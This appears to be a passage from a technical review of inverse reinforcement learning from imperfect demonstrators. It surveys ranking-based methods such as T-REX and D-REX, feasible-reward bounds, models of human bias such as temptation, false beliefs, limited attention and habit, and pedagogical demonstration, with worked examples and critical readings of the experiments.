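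On small grids, Beliaev and Pedarsani tried 121 combinations of accuracy and precision, with five simulated demonstrators in each. IRLEED did 30.3% better on average than maximum-entropy IRL. They also tested it on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game. With the least accurate and least precise simulated pilots, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best pilot, while the same algorithm without the extra terms scored 0.68 times as much. But the best pilot in that test scored only 171, compared with 277 when all the pilots were good, and IRLEED still scored well below what it achieved with good data.

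One experiment included recordings of skilled people playing Atari games. In Q\*bert, adding these recordings to simulated expert play raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336. The recordings came from screenshots of web browsers, and their colours and timing differed from the simulator's. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can use mismatched recordings, but it is weaker evidence of how well IRLEED handles human error.

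*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) had used a similar split to study differences in style. For example, tennis players all want to win, but some rush the net and others wait for mistakes. The method learns one reward for the shared task and another for each strategy. It worked on two simulated tasks and with a real table tennis robot, but it assumes that every demonstrator is close to optimal at the task.

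### Learning from rankings

A learner may not need to model mistakes if it knows which demonstrations are better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) noted in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that IRL usually infers a reward function that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal. Their method, T-REX, instead infers one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

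T-REX trains a neural network to give each state a reward. Adding these up gives every trajectory a total, and the probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is

exp(totalⱼ) / (exp(totalᵢ) + exp(totalⱼ))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. Training adjusts the network until it gives the known rankings a high probability. To get enough examples from a few demonstrations, T-REX compares thousands of short clips, assuming that a clip from a better demonstration is usually better. It then uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward signal, to train a policy to maximise the learned reward.

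If a robot moves one metre in the worst demonstration, two in the next and three in the best, the network may learn that moving faster earns more reward. A policy trained on that reward could then move much further than three metres. The method relies on the trend continuing beyond the demonstrations. If people fill glasses to 30%, 50% and 70%, and the fuller ones rank higher, a learner might keep pouring after the glass is full.

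Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. They trained an agent on the true reward, saved copies of it at different stages of training, and ranked the copies by the reward they earned. For one robot, T-REX learned from only the 9, 12 or 24 worst runs. Across robots and Atari games, its policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. T-REX was also robust to substantial errors in the rankings.

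Ranking demonstrations takes effort, so *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that produces the rankings automatically. D-REX trains a policy by behavioural cloning, runs it with increasing amounts of randomness, ranks the noisier runs lower, and gives the rankings to T-REX. It assumes that the original demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that adding more noise makes the cloned policy steadily worse. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could outperform its demonstrators by a wide margin.

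They also prove that a learner will beat the demonstrator if

demonstrator's shortfall > difference in features + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how much less reward the demonstrator earns than the best policy. The difference in features measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 in the reward of some state adds 2 to the required shortfall. The theorem explains why a poor demonstrator is easier to beat, but checking its condition requires knowing the true reward function.

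*Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu, 2023) refines D-REX by accounting for how much two runs differ in noise. Its method, LERP, divides the difference in the runs' total rewards by √(log ηᵢ − log ηⱼ), where ηᵢ and ηⱼ are the shares of random actions in the noisier and less noisy run. The learned total rewards should therefore differ greatly between runs with 5% and 95% noise, and much less between runs with 50% and 55%.

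Huo and colleagues compared LERP with other imitation methods on 12 tasks, using partly trained agents as demonstrators. LERP scored highest on 10 of them. These are four of the average scores:

| Task | Cloned policy | D-REX | LERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 973 | 1,541 | 2,809 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 697 | 395 | 613 |
| Pong | −13.0 | −20.6 | −8.2 |
| Q\*bert | 560 | 27,968 | 9,623 |

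D-REX did extremely well on Q\*bert but worse than its cloned policy on Ant and Pong. On Pong it did slightly worse than random play, which scored −20.2, possibly because extra noise doesn't always make behaviour steadily worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises this objection about complex tasks.

Huo and colleagues also checked whether LERP's learned reward could rank runs by an agent better than any of the demonstrators. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.96 for Ant but −0.62 for Hopper, so it tended to rank good Hopper runs in the wrong order. LERP still scored higher than every other method on Hopper, so a learned reward can evidently improve a policy even when it is a poor guide to the best behaviour.

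### Several imperfect demonstrators

Rankings help little when demonstrators are equally good at different things. To learn from such demonstrators together, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner an upper limit on how far each one falls short of optimal. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

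Suppose three drivers each pass through the same three junctions. Going left is a minute faster at every junction, but each driver goes right at a different one, so nobody takes the fastest route. The learner is given that each choice makes a difference of exactly one minute and that no driver lost more than one minute in total. It isn't given which way is faster at any junction, so there are eight possibilities.

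If going right were faster at every junction, each driver would have lost two minutes, so the learner can rule that out. If going right were faster only at the first junction, the driver who went right at the second would have lost a minute at each of the first two junctions, which is also too much. The same reasoning rules out every possibility except the true one.

Real problems have many more possible reward functions, so Kim and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which the learner can still find a suitable one. Both sets require the limits to be true. In our example, a limit of half a minute would exclude the truth.

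The first theorem applies when some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy. The best policy's shortfall under any remaining reward function is then at most the distance between that mixture and the best policy, plus the mixture's average limit. So if the demonstrators are good enough and their limits are small enough, the best policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward function.

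The second theorem requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one demonstrator's behaviour would exceed their limit if that reward function were true. No demonstrator has to be close to optimal, but some of the limits must be nearly exact. If the learner were given only a limit of two minutes lost for each of the three drivers, it could no longer rule out that right was faster everywhere.

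The demonstrators must also have tried everything the best policy does, though not necessarily in one demonstration. Suppose a reward function gives the same positive reward to everything that any demonstrator did and zero to everything else. Every demonstrator is perfect under it, so no limit can exclude it. If the best policy includes an action that nobody tried, it earns less than the demonstrators under this reward function.

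Even when these conditions hold, some of the remaining reward functions are useless, such as one that assigns everything the same reward. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the remaining reward function that best separates the average demonstrator from a policy known to be worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning.

They tested the method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that let a traveller jump across the map. Demonstrators used the portals they knew about and otherwise walked. The score is the best policy's shortfall under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

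| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible rewards | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible rewards | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more interesting because each demonstrator missed 19 of the 20 portals. The feasible-reward method combined what they knew, while maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved. But maximum-entropy IRL assumed β = 1 for every demonstrator, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done with a fitted β.

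In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls to the others, so for any given tool, four of the five were wrong. Maximum-entropy IRL, which tends to reward whatever is common, preferred a perfect answer to one with at most one mistake only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The new method chose the perfect answer 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

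The method's main practical weakness is that someone must supply the limits. For cases where the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking the learner's performance. That check needs an independent way to judge performance, which may be missing when the goal is unknown.

### Errors that everyone makes

D-REX assumes that worse behaviour is a noisier version of better behaviour. IRLEED also allows for errors specific to each demonstrator, and Kim and colleagues allow for people having different skills. All three methods have trouble when every demonstrator makes the same mistake.

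Suppose three learner drivers all drive too close to the car in front, and an instructor ranks them by how many turns they missed. The first missed none, the second two and the third four. Driving too close lowers each driver's reward by 5 and each missed turn lowers it by 1, so their true rewards are −5, −7 and −9 and the ranking is correct. But the penalty for driving too close is the same for all three, so it cancels out of every comparison T-REX makes. The ranking would fit equally well if driving too close were worth 0 or +5. A car trained with T-REX could therefore learn to take every turn and still drive too close.

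D-REX might make this worse by treating the error as a goal. If it clones the best of these drivers and adds noise, the car will miss more turnings but will also drop back from the car in front now and then:

| Cloned driver | Missed turnings | Share of trip spent too close | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0 | 100% | −5 |
| Some noise | 1 | 70% | −4.5 |
| More noise | 2 | 40% | −4 |

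D-REX ranks these trips from top to bottom, although the true order is the reverse. The learner could fit this ranking with a reward function that penalises missed turnings, rewards driving close to other cars, or does both. Brown and colleagues suggest that a feature probably doesn't matter if it is equally common at every noise level. Here, driving close to other cars is harmful but becomes less common as noise increases, so it looks desirable.

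IRLEED has a similar problem. If every commuter wrongly believes there are roadworks on route A, the route seems 3.2 worse to them than it is. The method can put this error into the shared reward or into everybody's εᵢ, and both fit the data equally well. Since it penalises large εᵢ, it will tend to put the error into the shared reward and estimate that the commuters are accurate.

Suppose the three drivers reach a fourth junction where all of them go right, although left is a minute faster. Each has now lost two minutes. If the person setting the limits for Kim and colleagues' method also thinks right is faster, that person will still set each limit at one minute. The learner will then rule out the truth and conclude that right is faster at the fourth junction. With the correct limit of two minutes, the learner would still consider it possible that either direction is faster there.

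### What artificially degraded data can show

Most of these tests used simulated demonstrators that researchers had deliberately made worse or only partly trained. Such tests can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, and sometimes that it fails even on a simple game, as D-REX did on Pong.

Demonstrations from partly trained agents can't show how often human errors follow the same pattern as the agents' errors. A partly trained agent is improving on the true reward, so the difference between its early and late attempts tends to point towards better behaviour, which suits a method that extrapolates from rankings. A person who has driven too close to other cars for 20 years may have stopped improving in that respect, and comparing her early and late trips would not reveal the problem.

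Artificial errors may also be too independent. In the grid tests of IRLEED, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's error at random around zero. The average of five such errors is typically only 45% as large as one of them, so combining the demonstrators removes much of the error. People who learned from the same teacher, or who use the same awkward controls, may share errors that don't cancel. A harder test would give all the simulated demonstrators a shared error and check whether the learner copies it.

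## Models of bounded rationality fitted to people's choices

Pooling demonstrations doesn't cancel out an error that every demonstrator makes, but a learner that knows the cause of the error can allow for it. The learner needs a fairly specific account of that cause. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who misjudged how long his paper would take. Knowing only that he misjudged the time isn't enough, because he wanted to finish earlier than he did if he underestimated it, and even later if he overestimated it. A learner that assumes his mistakes are random cannot tell which of these he wanted.

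Several groups have therefore modelled particular reasons people err, such as temptation, false beliefs and limited time to think. Most of their tests with real people measured how well a model predicts behaviour, not how well it infers what people want.

### A walk past the donut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Her walk is a mistake whichever place she prefers. If she wanted donuts all along, she should have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started, and if she wanted to eat at the café, she shouldn't have stopped.

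Evans and colleagues explain it by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for

reward / (1 + k × d)

where k measures impatience. Under ordinary exponential discounting, each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so getting closer to two rewards never changes which one a person prefers. Hyperbolic discounting shrinks rewards steeply at first and then more slowly, so a small reward can overtake a larger one as the person approaches it.

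Suppose k is 1, and Alice values the café at 38 and donuts at 20. When she sets out, the café is 8 steps away. One branch of the donut shop is 6 steps away on her route to the café, and another is 5 steps away in a different direction. The café's discounted value is 38/9 = 4.2 and the nearer branch's is 20/6 = 3.3, so she heads for the café. Five steps later, she is one step from the donut shop on her route and three from the café. The discounted value of donuts is now 20/2 = 10 and that of the café is 38/4 = 9.5, so she goes into the donut shop.

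Alice is naive, so when she sets out she assumes that her later self will weigh the rewards as she does now. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she correctly predicts what she will want at each point. She knows that the short route would end at the donut shop, 6 steps away, which has a discounted value of only 20/7 = 2.9. A 10-step route to the café that avoids the shop has a discounted value of 38/11 = 3.5, so she takes that longer route.

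A learner's conclusions about the two women depend on which planner it assumes. Suppose it knows the map, k and the value of donuts, and has to infer how much the café is worth:

| Assumed planner | Conclusion about Alice | Conclusion about Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Probably prefers donuts, and went to the farther branch by mistake | Prefers the café, and took the longer route by mistake |
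| Naive hyperbolic | The café is worth between 30 and 40 | Prefers the café, and took the longer route by mistake |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | Made a mistake, since she should have foreseen the temptation | The café is worth between 37 and 40 |

The optimal model infers the opposite of Alice's preference. The naive model infers it correctly, but only a narrow range of values for the café fits her behaviour. If the café were worth less than 30, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more than 40, she would have resisted.

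The learner in the paper had much less information than this. It had to infer the value of each restaurant, what the person believed about opening hours, how noisy her choices were, and whether and how she discounted the future. It initially treated every value in a limited range as equally likely, and used the Boltzmann formula to turn discounted values into choice probabilities. It could infer preferences and errors together, despite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because researchers supplied the list of possible biases.

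### How people interpret the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of people who saw the same maps. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker had gone to the café twice before. They then rated four explanations of a new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

In the second experiment, people knew nothing about the walker's past. Thirty-one of them wrote explanations of Alice's walk, and 40 explained Beth's. Some suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch, or that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model's three leading explanations of each walk matched people's, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it fits only a narrow range of values.

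In the third, 50 people saw somebody eat donuts twice and go to the café once, by the long route. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that this person preferred donuts, while the full model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. Of the 50 people, 54% chose the café as the person's preference.

The match between 59% and 54% is weaker evidence than it looks. With 50 people, the 95% interval around 54% runs from about 40% to 68%. The paper gives a margin of 7 points, which is roughly one standard error. Also, 59% is a degree of belief, while 54% is a share of people. If everybody had thought the café 59% likely and chosen the more likely answer, all 50 would have chosen it. The experiment does show that many people didn't simply count meals.

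This test of reward inference judged the model against people's opinions about a fictional walker instead of the right answer. If people tend to see temptation where there is none, a model that agrees with them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard was a priority for later work.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models this kind of conflict as an interplay between a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. It shows that a learner assuming a single rational planner can infer the wrong goals and recommend changes that leave the person worse off. For example, somebody who concluded from Alice's walk that she loves donuts might open a donut shop next to her house.

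### False beliefs

The commuter who avoided route A because she wrongly believed it had roadworks chose sensibly given that belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat errors in general this way. They assume that a person acts almost optimally given her beliefs about how the world works, and they try to infer those beliefs.

To separate beliefs from preferences, their method first observes the person on tasks with known rewards. Suppose the commuter's boss sends her to a customer and tells her to get there as fast as possible. Route A is the fastest, but she takes B. Since her goal is known, the learner can infer that she thinks A is slower than B. It can then use this belief to interpret her drive to work, where her goal is unknown.

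The learner starts with a guess about where the person thinks each action leads. From this guess and the known rewards, it calculates how valuable each action would seem to her and how likely she would be to take it. It then adjusts the guess until her recorded actions are as likely as possible.

Observing a person do one known task isn't enough to infer their beliefs about what their actions do. For example, any drive a commuter takes to a customer could be explained by a belief that every road leads straight to the customer's door. Trips to several known destinations rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the learner to beliefs in which each action has an outcome that some real action could produce.

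Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated people with badly wrong beliefs about how their moves worked on a grid. A standard maximum-entropy learner could not recover the rewards when it assumed the beliefs were correct, but it could when given beliefs estimated from known tasks. Another learner, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the learner with known tasks. They connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

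Their experiment with people instead tested assistance for twelve players of Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. The learner described each player's beliefs by physical settings such as engine power and game speed. It inferred that players acted as though the game were slower than it was, and they also seemed to underestimate gravity. For each key press, the system worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and fired whichever thruster would take it there. With this assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

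The method clearly helped the players, but this doesn't prove that it identified their beliefs. Someone who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as though the game were slower. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier for anyone. The experiment didn't test whether the learner could infer what a player wanted.

False beliefs can change as people forget things. Someone may look for her phone in odd places because she misremembers where she last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person whose memories decay and who acts almost optimally on what she still remembers. The learner tracks many guesses about how fast she forgets and what she currently remembers, and gives more weight to those that predict her latest action.

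In simulations without human participants, a walker had to remember an object to know which way to turn at the end of a T-shaped maze. The learner could work out how forgetful the walker was from fewer than 100 steps. It already knew the maze, the task and how memories decay, so the simulations tested whether it could infer forgetfulness, not goals.

### Limited time to think

People often don't have time to work out the exact value of every action, but the Boltzmann model assumes they know it. Suppose a woman in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to find but stays the same length, she goes to the blue one. The Boltzmann model cannot explain this change, because the true value of each route is the same as before.

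In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) instead assume that a person runs a reasonable planning method but stops early. The number of steps she runs is her inference budget, which the learner tries to infer along with her rewards. The planning methods they use can stop at any point and still give an answer. Since the calculation for 20 steps includes those for all smaller budgets, a learner can test every budget up to 20 with little more computation than testing 20 alone.

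The first test of the idea used simulated people who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The learner inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each person looked, whereas a Boltzmann learner's estimates of β hardly differed between people who looked one move ahead and those who looked 20.

The other tests used records of real people. In a colour game, a speaker saw three colours and described one so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch was more purple. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would interpret a word. In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player considered. The rival chess model used a fixed amount of search but estimated how much players relied on that search rather than on their first instincts.

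| Task | How people were grouped | Accuracy of rival model | Accuracy of budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze: next move | Individually | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game: intended colour | By skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game: intended colour | By difficulty of the round | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess: next move | By player's rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess: next move | By opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
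| Chess: next move | By time limit | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The large gain in the maze is unsurprising, because Jacob and colleagues generated the maze data from the budget model. On human data, the two kinds of model were within one percentage point of each other.

The colour game is especially useful because it tests goal inference with real people and a known right answer, the colour that the speaker had to describe. A model that assumed no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3%, so a better account of people's thinking could add little. In chess, the researchers assumed that everybody wanted to win, so they tested only prediction. The maze learner had to infer the value of each exit, but the paper reports only how well it recovered the budgets. The paper suggests that the learner's remaining prediction errors came from mistakes about the exits.

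The estimated budgets did follow sensible patterns. Stronger chess players appeared to search more, as did players with stronger opponents or more time. In the colour game, the model with no reasoning about the listener fitted the weakest players, while a mixture fitted stronger ones. The model may therefore be better at estimating how much people think than at predicting what they will do next.

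### Limited attention

In the peanut example, the learner went wrong because it assumed that the shopper had seen every packet on the shelf. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer what a person notices. They assume that a driver picks a set of objects to think about and then plans as though nothing else were on the road:

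P(set) ∝ exp(real value of the resulting plan − number of objects + bias)

The bias covers habits of attention that don't depend on the current task. A driver from southern California may habitually ignore ice, while one from North Dakota looks out for it.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice would improve a driver's plan by 5. The model subtracts 1 for noticing it, so without any bias, the odds that she notices the ice are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. A bias of −10 against noticing ice reduces the exponent to −6, so she notices it about once in 400 trips. But if overlooking a parked car would make her plan worse by 80, even a bias of −50 leaves her almost certain to see the car. The learner then can't determine whether she has a bias against noticing parked cars. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 simulated drivers, as their learner recovered biases about ice and traffic cones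 well but was less accurate about parked cars.

They also compared their method with standard IRL on a small grid, where ice made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 100 drives by somebody who tended to overlook ice. The standard learner was given the real rewards for the goal, cones and cars, but it could fit an extra reward for driving on ice, as well as the discount factor and the amount of noise.

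Even with this freedom, standard IRL's best attempt was much noisier than the original driving and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often, while the fitted policy crossed the first but largely avoided the second. Ignoring ice evidently leads to different driving than liking it does. But Banerjee and colleagues picked this scenario to show that standard IRL can fail, and they generated the data from their own model, so the comparison doesn't show how often it would fail with real drivers.

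A more realistic test used ten traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which the surrounding cars followed routes recorded on real roads. The driver under study was an AI policy that could see only one other vehicle, which the attention model chose. From the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving, the learner could estimate three attention biases for each of 215 simulated drivers. The learner was given the reward function, so these experiments tested whether it could infer what drivers overlook rather than what they want.

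### Errors that repeat

All of these models require a researcher to guess why people err. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) assumes only that people tend to repeat their errors. The ordinary Boltzmann model does not capture this because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, once the reward and the situation are known. If a person takes a slow route to work four days running, the model still predicts the fast route on the fifth.

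Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The new model assumes that each person keeps one policy, so every action is evidence about what they will do later. For the earlier commuter, route A is worth 2 and route B is worth 1, so with β = 1 the ordinary model gives A a probability of 73%, whatever she did before. Her policy is her probability of taking A. Laidlaw and Dragan also give more initial weight to policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same situation. With their setting for this weighting, and her average reward per trip in the exponent, the new model initially gives A a probability of 67%. After one morning on B, it gives B a probability of 79%, and after four mornings on B, about 95%.

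Most tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for producing policies that were successful and varied. They then trained a second network on games played by 50,000 of these policies to predict a player's next action from earlier ones.

They tested the model on records of pairs of people playing the cooking game Overcooked in three kitchens. In all three, the ordinary Boltzmann model and a model of optimal play predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a policy cloned from other people's games, even though its networks were not trained on human play. It learned each player's habits during a single game of about three minutes. The researchers set β = 10 for both the new model and the ordinary one rather than fitting it to people,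 which may have put the ordinary model at a disadvantage, though no value of β would have let that model learn a player's habits.

In another experiment, AI partners trained with players drawn from the new model did consistently better than partners trained with Boltzmann-rational players, and nearly as well as partners trained with a clone of human play. The teammate in this test was also a clone of human play, not a person, though earlier research had found that scores with such a clone predicted scores with people well. Giving the AI partner a memory of its teammate's earlier actions made little difference, so the improvement may have come from practising with a wider range of players rather than from adapting to each one. However, Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may simply be harder to train.

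The reward was known throughout. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but they left this to later work, and better predictions do not always bring better inferences about goals. Allowing for habits also makes repeated behaviour less informative. If the learner initially considers it equally likely that the commuter prefers A by 1 or B by 1, then after four mornings on B, the ordinary model with β = 1 makes a preference for B 55 times as likely as a preference for A. The new model makes it only 2.5 times as likely, and no number of mornings on B could raise this above about 2.7, since she may have settled on the worse route long ago and stuck to it. A higher β would raise the limit. A learner using this model would be harder to mislead, but it would gain little from watching one person repeat the same journey and would need to see her in other situations.

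### Several causes at once

A person can be impatient, forgetful and set in her ways, and a learner that allows for only one of these may wrongly attribute the effects of the others to it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with a discount factor, the chance of planning only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and the chance of a lapse unrelated to value. It also includes a precision setting, much like β, for departures that the other terms don't explain. The paper studies language models, so it offers a way to combine these explanations but no evidence about how common each one is in people.

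Combining them also gives the learner more ways to explain the same behaviour. Alice might have gone into the donut shop because she was impatient, looked only one step ahead or had a momentary lapse, and the learner can't tell which from a single walk.

A learner can also keep the ordinary Boltzmann model but trust people less where they are likely to be biased, by lowering β for those choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this for people's comparisons of language-model answers, and suggests that it could also work with demonstrations. A learner that used a low β near the donut shop would mostly ignore Alice's decision to go in. It would learn more from her earlier decision to walk past the turning for the nearer branch, and could correctly conclude that she preferred the café. It wouldn't need a formula for temptation, but someone would still have to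 tell it that the donut shop is likely to bias her choices.

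## How people demonstrate when they intend to teach

People sometimes act inefficiently on purpose when somebody is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who just wants dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food. A cook who is teaching a beginner might wash their hands thoroughly where the beginner can see. This takes longer, but it teaches the beginner that raw chicken shouldn't touch anything else.

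### From doing to showing

Ho and colleagues build their model of teaching in three steps. They start with a person who is simply doing the task and is Boltzmann-rational:

P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a) / λ)

Q* is the optimal action value and λ is the temperature, or 1/β. P_doing(j | R) is the product of the probabilities of the actions in trajectory j.

They then add an observer, who assumes that the person is just doing the task and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function:

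P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the observer's prior, which gives every candidate reward function the same probability. Finally, a teacher who knows the true reward function chooses a trajectory by how strongly it would lead this observer to the truth:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories. At α = 0 the teacher chooses at random. At α = 1 the teacher chooses each trajectory in proportion to the probability the observer would then give to the truth. As α goes to infinity, the teacher always chooses the most informative trajectory.

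The last formula comes from psychological research on teaching by example. Somebody teaching the concept of even numbers could give either 2, 2 and 2 or 2, 18 and 202 as examples. Random draws would produce either set equally often, but a beginner who saw the first would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a player can reach a goal by two equally long routes. One crosses only white tiles, which everybody knows are safe. The other crosses an orange tile, which is either safe or costs 2 points, and the observer initially considers both equally likely. With λ = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

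| | White route | Orange route |
|---|---|---|
| A doer takes it if orange is safe | 50% | 50% |
| A doer takes it if orange is dangerous | 88% | 12% |
| Observer's probability that orange is safe, after seeing it | 36% | 81% |
| A teacher with α = 1 takes it if orange is safe | 31% | 69% |
| A teacher with α = 5 takes it if orange is safe | 2% | 98% |

If orange is safe, a doer has no reason to prefer either route, but a teacher prefers the orange one. Oddly, if orange were dangerous, a teacher with α = 1 would step on it 23% of the time, about twice as often as a doer, because the teacher's formula does not directly include points.

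### Choosing a path to a goal

Ho and colleagues tested the model with 60 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 59. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals and knew which one held the reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching that goal. The other group had to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did after seeing their moves.

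Players could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Somebody heading for the goal in the lower right corner would also go right first, so the model predicts that teachers will tend to go up first. It makes a similar prediction for one other goal. For these two goals, people who were showing took the less ambiguous path on an average of 1.82 of their three attempts at each goal, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The people who were showing did this even though their partner would learn the goal anyway when the player reached it.

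For the lower right goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups. But people who were showing swerved (changed direction more than once) on an average of 0.83 out of 3 attempts, compared with 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that swerving may signal an intention to head straight for the goal, perhaps because a zigzag is the closest thing to a diagonal on a grid. They tested for swerving only after noticing it in the data, so this result is weaker evidence than the one they predicted.

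### Detours over safe tiles

In a second experiment, people had to teach something that a partner could use on a different grid. White tiles were always safe, and reaching a yellow tile ended the round and earned 10 points. Each of the other colours, orange, purple and cyan, was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Ho and colleagues analysed data from 58 people. Everybody practised with all eight, then played a round with each, knowing which colours were safe. Half of them also knew that a partner would watch and then play on another grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

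People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe colours:

| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
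| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Extra steps and safe tiles carried no penalty, so these detours only took the players extra time, and the two groups won similar numbers of points.

The Boltzmann model described the doing group better, and the teaching model described the showing group better. The teaching model did better on the showing group even though the researchers could make the Boltzmann model as random as they needed to fit the data, so the detours were not just careless play. The teaching model has four adjustable settings and the Boltzmann model has one, but this extra flexibility did not make it the better model of the doing group. The best-fitting α for the showing group was 1 for five of the reward functions and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three, so the experiment gives little information about how strongly people favour informative paths.

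Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded games to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task and looks for the reward function that makes their demonstrations most likely. Overall, the algorithm learned rewards closer to the true ones from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it.

A learner can benefit from teaching without knowing that it is being taught, because the teacher chooses actions with such a learner in mind. In the two-route example, when orange is safe, the same observer gives the truth an average probability of 58% after watching a doer and 80% after watching a teacher with α = 5.

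The researchers also reduced the algorithm's room for error by not letting it give any colour a value above zero. When somebody looped over orange tiles, it could conclude at most that orange was harmless, which was correct. Without the limit, it might have concluded that they liked orange. A standard learner may therefore do worse with teachers when it has to consider that they might enjoy what they are pointing out.

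### Balancing the task and the lesson

Real teachers usually care about the task as well as the lesson. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, therefore gave the teacher a reward for both:

teacher's reward for a step = task reward + κ × (increase in the observer's probability for the truth)

κ measures how much the teacher cares about informing the observer. Suppose orange is safe, but the orange route now scores 1 point less than the white one. An observer will put the probability that orange is safe at 85% after seeing someone take the orange route, and at 43% after seeing them take the white one. That difference is worth about 4.2 points to a teacher with κ = 10, who will usually take the orange route, but only 0.8 points to a teacher with κ = 2, who usually won't.

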